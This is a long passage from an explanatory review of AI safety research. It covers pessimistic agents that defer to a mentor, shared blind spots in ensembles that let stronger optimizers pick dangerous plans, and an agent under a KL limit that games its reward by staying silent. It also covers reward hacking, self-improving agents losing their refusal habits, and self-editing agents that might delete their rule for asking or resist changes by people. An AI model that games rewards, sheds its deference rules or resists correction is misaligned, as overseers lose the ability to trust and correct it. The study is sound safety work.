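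The test runs only once, so a robot that passes it gets no later warning if its model stops fitting. The robot can also lose a warning before it has enough data to detect a poor fit. In the wet-floor example, the robot with β = 0.95 drops the damp model after about 19 mornings, when it has probably seen about six wet floors. The dry model predicts about four, so six wouldn't be suspicious. After 100 mornings, 30 wet floors would be, because the dry model gives only about a 1% chance of that many. By then the vase warning has been missing for about 80 mornings. Testing for fit would help more if the robot kept every model until one of them had passed.

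Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give each observation less weight. If the robot counted each morning as a tenth of an observation, 100 mornings would leave the odds at about 4.7 to 1 instead of nearly 6 million to 1. In the regression problems they studied, this kind of correction returned the learner to the best available model. In the kitchen, it only delays the loss, because the dry model is the better of the two at predicting wet floors. After 1,000 mornings, the odds would again be nearly 6 million to 1.

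Designers could also give every model a minimum weight, which would help the robot recover when the world changes. Suppose a pipe starts leaking after 1,000 mornings, and the floor is then wet 60% of the time. The damp model would need about 400 more mornings to match the dry model's weight without a minimum, but only about 36 with a minimum of one in a million.

A model is guaranteed to stay in the plausible set only if its minimum weight is at least 1 − β. The minimum weights can't add up to more than 1, so an agent with β = 0.95 could protect at most 20 models. With β = 0.9999995, it could protect two million, which is still very few compared with all the programs in Cohen and Hutter's class. Minimum weights also protect models whose warnings are false. If the mentor broke a vase and nothing bad happened, the disaster model would still stay in the set, and the robot would keep asking about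 vases forever.

Twins avoid that problem. The agent can't tell a model from its twin using evidence about wet floors, but it can rule out the twin as soon as it sees a vase break harmlessly. The warning therefore lasts until the agent has evidence about that particular danger. For events that have already happened, designers would need something similar, such as a version of each surviving model that includes the kettle's faulty wiring, but they could add it only if they had thought of the wiring.

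Making the robot less sure of everything gives it a stronger incentive to wait, but also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of their game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

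Carey argues that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions than a correct prior and a correct set of possible rewards. One possibility is a small, verified module that only has to work as written. It could stop the robot even if all of the robot's models were wrong about the vase, as long as a person noticed the danger in time to give the command.

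## Can strong optimization find actions that all the models wrongly call safe?

Misleading data can prevent a warning by shifting weight between an agent's models, but harder optimization can prevent one even if the weights stay the same. An agent that searches through more plans has more chances to find a dangerous one that every model rates as safe. The agent doesn't ask for help with that plan because its models don't disagree about it.

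### Why agreement means less after a search

Suppose the coffee robot's planner produces 100,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous. Five models check each plan, and the robot consults its mentor if any of them rates the plan as dangerous. Each model misses 5% of dangerous plans. If the misses are independent, a dangerous plan gets past all five with probability 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million, so the expected number of dangerous plans that pass is about 0.00003.

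Now suppose the five models share a blind spot that covers 1% of dangerous plans. Perhaps none of their training data showed what happens when two cleaning fluids mix. Each model may still miss 5% of dangerous plans overall, so it looks no worse when tested alone. But on average one dangerous plan now passes all five, and adding more models with the same blind spot would not help.

| Plans searched | Dangerous plans | Expected to pass, independent misses | Expected to pass, shared blind spot | Chance that at least one passes, shared blind spot |
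|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.00003 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10 | 99.996% |

If the robot picked at random among the plans that all five models approve, it would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a dangerous one. But an optimizer picks the plan with the highest score, and a dangerous plan may score well because it takes a shortcut that safe plans avoid. In the extreme case where every dangerous plan outscores every safe one, the robot carries out a dangerous plan whenever at least one is approved. If it chooses from 100,000 approved plans, the chance of this is 63%.

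Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If the designers tested the five models on 50 known dangerous plans, there would be a 60% chance that none of the plans would be wrongly called safe by all five.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in agents that plan with a learned world model. The agent looks for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to find actions whose reward the model overestimates, and even slight errors in the model can become dangerous.

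### Staying close to an imitator

Designers could restrain the search by keeping the agent close to behaviour they already trust. Language-model developers do something like this. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ base) = the agent's average of ln(agent's probability for its action / base model's probability for that action).

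If an agent always takes an action that the base model gives a 1% probability, its divergence from the base model is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base model gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite, so no finite budget allows it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why keeping an agent close to a base model protects less than it seems to. The designers trust the human, but the base model only imitates the human. Suppose the human would never sweep the vase aside. A Bayesian imitator averages over many models of the human, and in an unfamiliar kitchen some of those models still predict sweeping, so the imitator might give it a probability of 1%. An agent that always sweeps then has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the human.

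Their main theorem concerns the moment when an unprecedented event E occurs. From then on, some policy earns almost the highest value the agent thinks possible, while its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the run, is at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. U is the utility function that the agent maximizes, v is the value the policy has to beat, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The third term is the hardest to interpret, but a suitable choice of v can shrink it, though the value may then be slightly lower. The bound does not depend on how safe the human is or on how long the policy runs.

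The proof again gives every model of the human a twin among the imitator's models. The twin predicts the same actions until E and a near-optimal pursuit of reward afterwards. It takes at most Δ extra bits to describe, so until E its weight stays at least 2^−Δ times the original's. After E, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. If Δ is 30, switching to that behaviour uses about 21 nats in total, whether the agent then runs for an hour or a year.

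The pessimistic agent judged each plan by the worst case, so twins made it careful. The imitator here averages over the twins, which gives a small probability to behaviour the human would never show, and the optimizer amplifies that probability. If the agent can keep its reward high only by taking control of its reward signal, the theorem allows a policy that does so.

More training data barely helps, because the safe budget grows only as fast as the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen. That complexity increases as the human's record grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

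Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. They rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. The agent also started from Mixtral, and was designed so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a cap of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

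With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget early to set up this pattern and needed very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it established the pattern only some of the time.

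A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from real human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

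With the same total budget, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more common at 20. A developer who watched only the average divergence per word would have seen it fall.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The optimizer found silence, a simple behaviour that the base model never ruled out. The theory also predicts that near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is optimal, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

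Their proposed alternative keeps the KL limit but replaces the base model with the help-seeking imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true model of the human is among its top models, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so any policy is at least as far from the imitator as from the human:

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ human).

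Under any finite budget, therefore, the agent cannot take an action that the human would never take. The inequality holds for every policy, no matter how hard someone searched for it. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes, however, no policy is close enough to the imitator, so the agent must be free to stop and ask. Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

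### What small ensembles catch

Practical systems often replace the full range of plausible models with an ensemble, a handful of neural networks trained for the same task. They use disagreement between the networks as a proxy for uncertainty.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, applied this to planners that learn from a fixed set of records. They train dynamics models, which predict the state that follows an action, and mark situations as unknown where they can't guarantee that the predictions are accurate. A simulated plan that enters an unknown situation stays there and receives a large penalty. The planner then optimizes inside this pessimistic simulation. *MOReL* got the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

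They also prove that no policy's value in the simulation can exceed its true value by more than

2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

plus a term for errors about the starting state. R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, and α is the prediction error allowed in known situations. More search can't get around this bound, because it applies to every policy. However, the bound is often loose. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01 it is 198, while all possible values lie between −100 and 100.

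It also requires a reliable test for what is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how MOReL, in practice, measures the disagreement between any two members of its ensemble, so a situation where all the members make the same mistake would count as known.

Language models are usually optimized to score well on a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models. They used a much larger "gold" model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

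They then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With a single reward model, the chosen response's gold score eventually falls as its trained score rises, which is called overoptimization. This did not happen when they ranked responses by the lowest of the five scores, as the maxmin rule would, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Ranking by the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but they stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

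The five models in each ensemble had the same pretraining and data and differed only in random details of the final training. To test how much shared pretraining matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made reward models from each. All the reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time.

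That variety made ensembles more useful. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting system 85.3% of the time. Summaries chosen by ensembles won 87.3% of the time with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining.

Even the more varied ensembles rewarded some of the same bad habits. As reinforcement learning went on, the share of the assistant's answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with roughly 8% in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, except in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, where they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every model in the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the optimizer pushes outputs far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Unlike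 Coste and colleagues, they found that taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other ways of combining scores.

### Newer evidence on disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each evaluator's error into a part that all J evaluators share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J,

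expected disagreement = Var(own) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover it, because the scores would stay the same if a response were worse by some amount and every evaluator overrated it by that much more. Recovering the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

In one audit, a panel of four evaluators was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If every pair's errors were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.56, and even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent evaluators. The evaluators may be somewhat more independent than these figures suggest, because the audit measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares.

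In another audit, five evaluators scored 32 attempted answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and choosing the one with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer for 13, a difference well within chance. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for 44. The panel did slightly better than single evaluators and overrated its choices much less. However, choosing among 32 answers is a light search, and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

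Afrin and Shihab also bound how much search can inflate the winning score. Apart from a fixed offset, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v · ln K), where K is the number of candidates and v measures the spread of the average's error. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by only 41%. That seems much milder than the robot example, where a tenfold search found ten times as many dangerous plans, but the bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. A blind spot is different because the error there is already as large as it can be, and more search only makes the blind spot easier to find.

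Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used reinforcement learning to train models against three reward models. The more strongly they had held a model to its starting behaviour in earlier training, the more reward hacking they measured later, with scores of 31, 43 and 146. Disagreement between the reward models also rose slightly. But three scores would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the gap used to detect hacking was mostly negative, which they define as the opposite of hacking. The training also rewarded the reward models' average score without taking their disagreement into account, so the experiment doesn't test a rule that responds to disagreement.

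Results for dynamics models are more encouraging, at least in familiar regions. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stops a simulated run when any two models' predictions differ too much. Without that step, performance fell below the baseline. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) reports that, in regions that expert demonstrations cover, prediction error was generally greater where the models disagreed more. It uses disagreement only to rank what to explore, not as a calibrated estimate of error. Neither finding covers regions where all the models agree and are wrong.

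### What the idealized designs have that ensembles lack

The idealized designs assume that the plausible set contains the true model. If it does, the models have no shared blind spots, because the true model identifies every dangerous plan as dangerous. No dangerous plan would pass by mistake, however many plans the planner searched.

Search still matters a little with a guardrail. If riskier plans get more reward, a strong optimizer will choose plans just under the guardrail's threshold, so designers can't assume that typical plans will be much safer than the riskiest plan allowed.

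A small ensemble has no comparable guarantee. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) follows the common practice of using a finite ensemble to approximate the whole posterior. Suppose one model with 1% of the posterior weight correctly predicts that a plan is dangerous. Even if the ensemble's members were drawn independently from the posterior, an ensemble of five would include that model only about 5% of the time, and it would take 299 members to have a 95% chance of including it. A pessimistic agent with β above 0.99 would always include it. Real ensembles are probably worse than random draws, because their members learn from the same data in much the same way. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities.

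But no one can calculate the worst case over all computable models, so any real agent will have some version of the ensemble's problem.

### Possible defences

The best-tested defence is to make the models more varied. Separate pretraining gave a limited improvement in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but all their models still learned from the same kind of text and the same human preferences. Variety can't correct for a danger that is missing from all the models' training data. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both.

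A second possibility is to check each plan by searching for any model that fits the data but predicts that the plan is dangerous, instead of consulting five fixed models. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses an idealized version of this in its analysis of MOReL, where an action counts as known only if all models consistent with the data make similar predictions about it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes a worst case, but only over a fixed ensemble.

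The bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues tested the exact form of this search for a dissenting model, since a computer could check every model. None of the neural network experiments described here tried the search on a new plan. The search for dissenting models has to keep up with the search for plans. If it finds a dissenting model for 90% of the plans in the robot's blind spot, the expected number of dangerous plans that pass falls from 1 to 0.1, but a tenfold larger search for plans brings it back to 1. If the search for dissenting models is too permissive, it will find one for every plan, and the robot will never act without asking for help.

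Designers can also limit the search for plans. If the robot considers 1,000 plans instead of 100,000, the expected number of dangerous plans that pass falls from 1 to 0.01. The small KL penalty that stopped overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' experiments is a version of this limit. But Cohen and colleagues' teacher stayed within a strict KL limit and still found behaviour its designers would not have wanted. A cap also excludes good plans that a longer search would have found, so developers who want a more capable system have a reason to raise it.

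The remaining option is to gather the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab call for. The robot could ask its mentor about randomly chosen plans, including some that all its models approve. Afrin and Shihab tried something similar with a panel of evaluators, using checked answers to estimate the error that the panel shares. Their method gave a valid limit on the error, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. If the robot's mistakes may be permanent, the mentor would also have to answer before the robot acts.

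## Does further training make language models less willing to abstain or ask?

It can, but the effect depends heavily on what the training rewards. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and it is indirect because a pessimistic agent decides when to ask by comparing its world models, while a language model has no set of world models to compare. It has learned a habit of saying "I don't know" in some situations, and more training can weaken or strengthen that habit even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

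A direct test would take an agent that defers when its models disagree, run it through several rounds of self-improvement, and check whether it still defers when it should. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), agents discuss what they have learned between generations and must state whether they agree with each other. They expressed outright disagreement in 73 of 1,354 posts. But they use disagreements to improve their shared notes and don't hand any decisions to a mentor.

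*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows how disagreement can fade without being resolved. Groups of ten agents, all running the same language model, debated questions for three rounds and conformed more with each round. The study identified 100 questions that agents running the model Ministral got right when they corrected their own work but wrong when they debated. On 96 of these, at least one agent had the right answer in the first round of debate. A rule for asking for help when agents disagree would therefore have had more disagreement to detect before the debate than after it. However, the agents only debated, and the study did not retrain them.

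### Why training can favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy even when q is tiny. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure, so developers who optimize for these scores are training models to guess.

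A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points, guessing pays only when

q − λ(1 − q) > 0, which means q > λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. If the coffee robot should sweep the vase aside only when it is 99.9% sure that this is harmless, the penalty has to be 999. The threshold is higher still if asking brings some reward, for example because a mentor then finishes the job.

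Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They argue that adding a few tests for made-up answers won't help much while most tests still reward guessing.

### Refusals after reasoning training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four small open models refused to answer before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in the other models too.

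They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by leaving out a key number, and rewarded only "I don't know" on these. The same model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although all its training problems were mathematical. Its accuracy on ordinary school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training. The smallest model still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and needed a larger share of unanswerable training problems before it learned to refuse.

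This remedy teaches a model to notice when a question has no answer, but gives it no reason to admit that a solvable problem is too hard. On solvable problems, "I don't know" still earns no reward, the same as a wrong answer. An agent whose world models disagree usually faces a question that has an answer it doesn't know, such as what happens when the vase breaks.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline on a much broader test, with 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they were worse even on maths and science questions. Making a model larger had almost no effect.

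Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on people's preferences mostly increased abstention. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced it, as the scoring argument predicts. But training on example answers had already made the model much worse at abstaining when a question lacked necessary context, so rewards for guessing can't explain the whole decline.

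The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. This failure differs from a shared blind spot, where there is no doubt to detect. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, so the training hadn't completely removed the ability.

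### Agents that change their own memory and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve by changing their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They mostly measured whether the agents refused harmful requests. Refusing to write malicious code is different from admitting uncertainty, but an agent could lose either cautious habit while getting better at something else.

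In one experiment, a coding agent with fixed weights spent three rounds summarizing strategies from its earlier work. With those summaries in its memory, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

An agent can also lose its caution suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and found that an agent's behaviour stayed about equally safe until around round 60, then became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The coffee robot made a similar mistake when it stopped asking about vases after seeing its mentor shove a plastic pot aside.

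Safety usually declined more gradually in agents that retrained their own weights. Models that invented coding tasks and learned by solving them scored lower on safety tests afterwards, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one of these models, extra safety training only raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

The workflow experiment is the most relevant to designs that compare several models. An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find a workflow that scored higher on a coding benchmark. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts at each task and then chose among them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the final step chose a complete malicious program over a harmless simulation because the program was more detailed.

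A simple calculation suggests why. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, and the system refused only when all three did, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests, close to the measured 5.6%. If one refusal were enough to stop the system, it would refuse about 74%. Both figures are rough because real attempts by the same model aren't fully independent. Making several attempts made this system less cautious because it chose the best-looking answer, whereas a pessimistic agent would have followed the most cautious one.

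### Training a model to know its limits

Some training aims to make models better at recognizing what they can't do. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, use a self-improvement loop for this. The model invents tasks that it thinks it can or can't do, then judges each one eight times. Its reward is the share of those judgements that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, both models they tested did better:

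| Model | Consistency with its own judgements | Score on outside questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2% → 68.3% |

Kale and Dhami report gains of up to 28% and 12%, but these are relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the largest gains are about 9 and 7.

Only the last column compares the models with external ground truth. It reports F1 on a test of 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a model identifies with the share of its "unanswerable" labels that are correct. A model that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would score 66.7%, so the improvement could reflect a greater readiness to say "unanswerable" as well as better judgment about which questions are.

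Consistent judgements earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong, so a model that wrongly says eight times out of eight that it can do a task gets the full reward. The models also learned to raise their reward by inventing tasks that were too easy or needlessly complicated, so Kale and Dhami had to filter those out. The gains had largely levelled off by the last few rounds.

Other methods check a model's confidence against correct answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of

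correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. If it says it is 60% confident, it earns 0.36 on average, while claiming to be certain earns only 0.20. Honest confidence is the best policy, and a separate rule can then decide how much confidence is enough to act. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to build a threshold into rewards of this general kind, so that abstaining pays below it.

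Rewarding abstention directly can also work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) describes another reinforcement learning method that taught 8-billion-parameter models to abstain on unanswerable questions, which brought them closer to much larger commercial models.

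But a penalty for wrong answers that would make a rational agent appropriately cautious can make a trained model refuse almost everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty large enough that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, across 500 easy test questions, fell from about 1 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

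The model had learned from the hard questions to refuse easy ones too. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, it kept answering the easy ones. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model did not stop the model from collapsing into almost never answering. Both the training signal from the reward and the penalty's pull back towards the original model are multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half, but about 0.00002 when p is 0.00002, roughly where the model ended up. A larger model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

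Che and colleagues solve this by making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training. The model can abstain only after training, when its confidence is below a threshold. With this method, the small model became more accurate and answered more questions. The reward has to include a bonus for correct answers. Otherwise, a model that is right 40% of the time can score better by getting everything wrong and reporting zero confidence.

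This is useful for a system that will keep improving, because developers can set the threshold separately from the training. However, the experiments used only one family of models and short factual questions, and Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions so that a collapse was possible. They also read the model's confidence from its internal state, so it is unclear whether the method would work if the model had to state its confidence in words.

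### What newer models do

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. Studies of newer models have mostly tested finished products. These tests show whether the same weaknesses remain, but not how each stage of training affected the models.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models abstain when they should, using 6,069 robot instructions, each with an image. The abstention rate ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings, and its smaller versions abstained about as often as the full one. Both results match what Kirichenko and colleagues found in older models.

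More reasoning ability doesn't have to reduce abstention, though. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a different reward can increase abstention. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models tended to do better on a wide set of tests, including one of whether a model knows what it can answer. Most of the 18 models they tested, which were mainly from 2025 or earlier, still fell well short of people in self-awareness.

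Newer models also differ a lot from one another under the same incentives. *AbstentionBench* had already found variation, and *Relay-Bench* (2026) gives a clearer example. It offered no reward for abstaining, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave only one wrong final answer, and its error rate among the answers it gave was much lower than that of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test was small, with 90 responses across the three models, and Claude also gave the fewest usable answers. Safety filters stopped it from answering some encoded problems, so not all of its missing answers reflect an awareness of its limits.

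The most recent result concerns Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave AI agents scientific questions after removing the data needed to answer them. When the choices included "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", Opus 5.5 chose it 59% of the time, and it never chose it when the data were intact. But with the data missing, it still gave the benchmark's expected answer 37% of the time, and 85% of the time when it was not offered the option to abstain.

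## Would such an agent choose to remove its own rule for asking?

An agent that can edit its own code could delete its rule for asking, even without misleading data or further training. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it values its own future. A rule for asking is not always part of an agent's goals, so the best-known argument about self-editing agents, that they will leave their goals alone, does not always apply to it. The maxmin rule can also give an agent a reason to interfere with its own later choices.

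### Why an agent would keep its goals

In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that an agent's changes to its own software are unusually sensitive because they affect everything it does afterwards. If a change alters its goals, the agent will spend its whole future on something it doesn't care about now. In his example, an agent that loves books acquires the goal of burning them. That change is terrible by the agent's present goals, so the agent will protect its goals from change.

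He allows a few exceptions. In a conflict, for example, an agent may gain by adding to its goals a desire to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, and letting its opponent see the change, because the threat deters an attack. So an agent can have a reason to change itself now to control what it does later.

Omohundro also doubts that barriers would prevent self-editing. If an edit serves the agent's goals, the agent will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. An agent that couldn't change its source code might build another layer on top of it and edit that instead.

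Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, every action also selects the policy or the goals that the agent will have at the next step. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

| Agent | Whose later choices it predicts | Goals it judges by | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
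|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Makes no difference | The goals it will have then | Seeks it | Ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its own, as it is now | Its present goals | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its own, as it will be after the change | Its present goals | Avoids it | Resists changes by people |

Suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent enters the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because it still judges the future by games won and would stop trying to win if it entered the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original goals in every situation it actually reaches, even without a penalty for self-modification. *Model-based Utility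 Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do to it and always finds the best policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem's conclusion does not extend to agents with limited rationality.

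Even a perfectly rational agent that preserves its goals may not preserve its rule for asking. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often make an agent explore so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Exploring usually lowers the reward the agent expects, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop. It could likewise remove a rule that hands decisions to a mentor. If the rule isn't part of the agent's goals and the agent expects it to lower its reward, the reasoning that leads it to preserve its goals also gives it a reason to delete the rule.

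### How worst-case reasoning can turn against asking

The theorem also relies on the agent's best plan now still looking best when the time comes to carry it out. This holds for an agent with a single belief, because its estimate today is an average of the estimates it could have tomorrow. It can fail for a maxmin agent, which judges a whole plan by the model under which that plan does worst. Later, the agent judges the rest of the plan by whichever model is worst at that point, which may be a different one. It can therefore prefer a plan now while foreseeing that it will later prefer to depart from it. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

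The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In a version for the coffee robot, the kitchen counter will be in one of three states tomorrow morning. With probability 1/3, it will have a glass vase on it (R, for red). Otherwise it will have either a heavy pot (B, for black) or nothing (Y, for yellow), but the robot doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 is divided between these. A cloth will cover any object, so the robot will know whether something is there but not what it is.

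If the robot shoves the object aside, it clears the pot but breaks the vase. If it asks for help, the mentor can lift the vase but not the pot. If the counter is empty, the robot succeeds either way. Success is worth 1 and failure 0.

| Plan | Vase (R) | Pot (B) | Empty (Y) | Guaranteed the evening before | Guaranteed once something is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
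| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Let b be the probability of the pot, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In the evening, the plan to act is worth b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3 whatever b is. The plan to ask is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), or 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3, so the robot plans to act.

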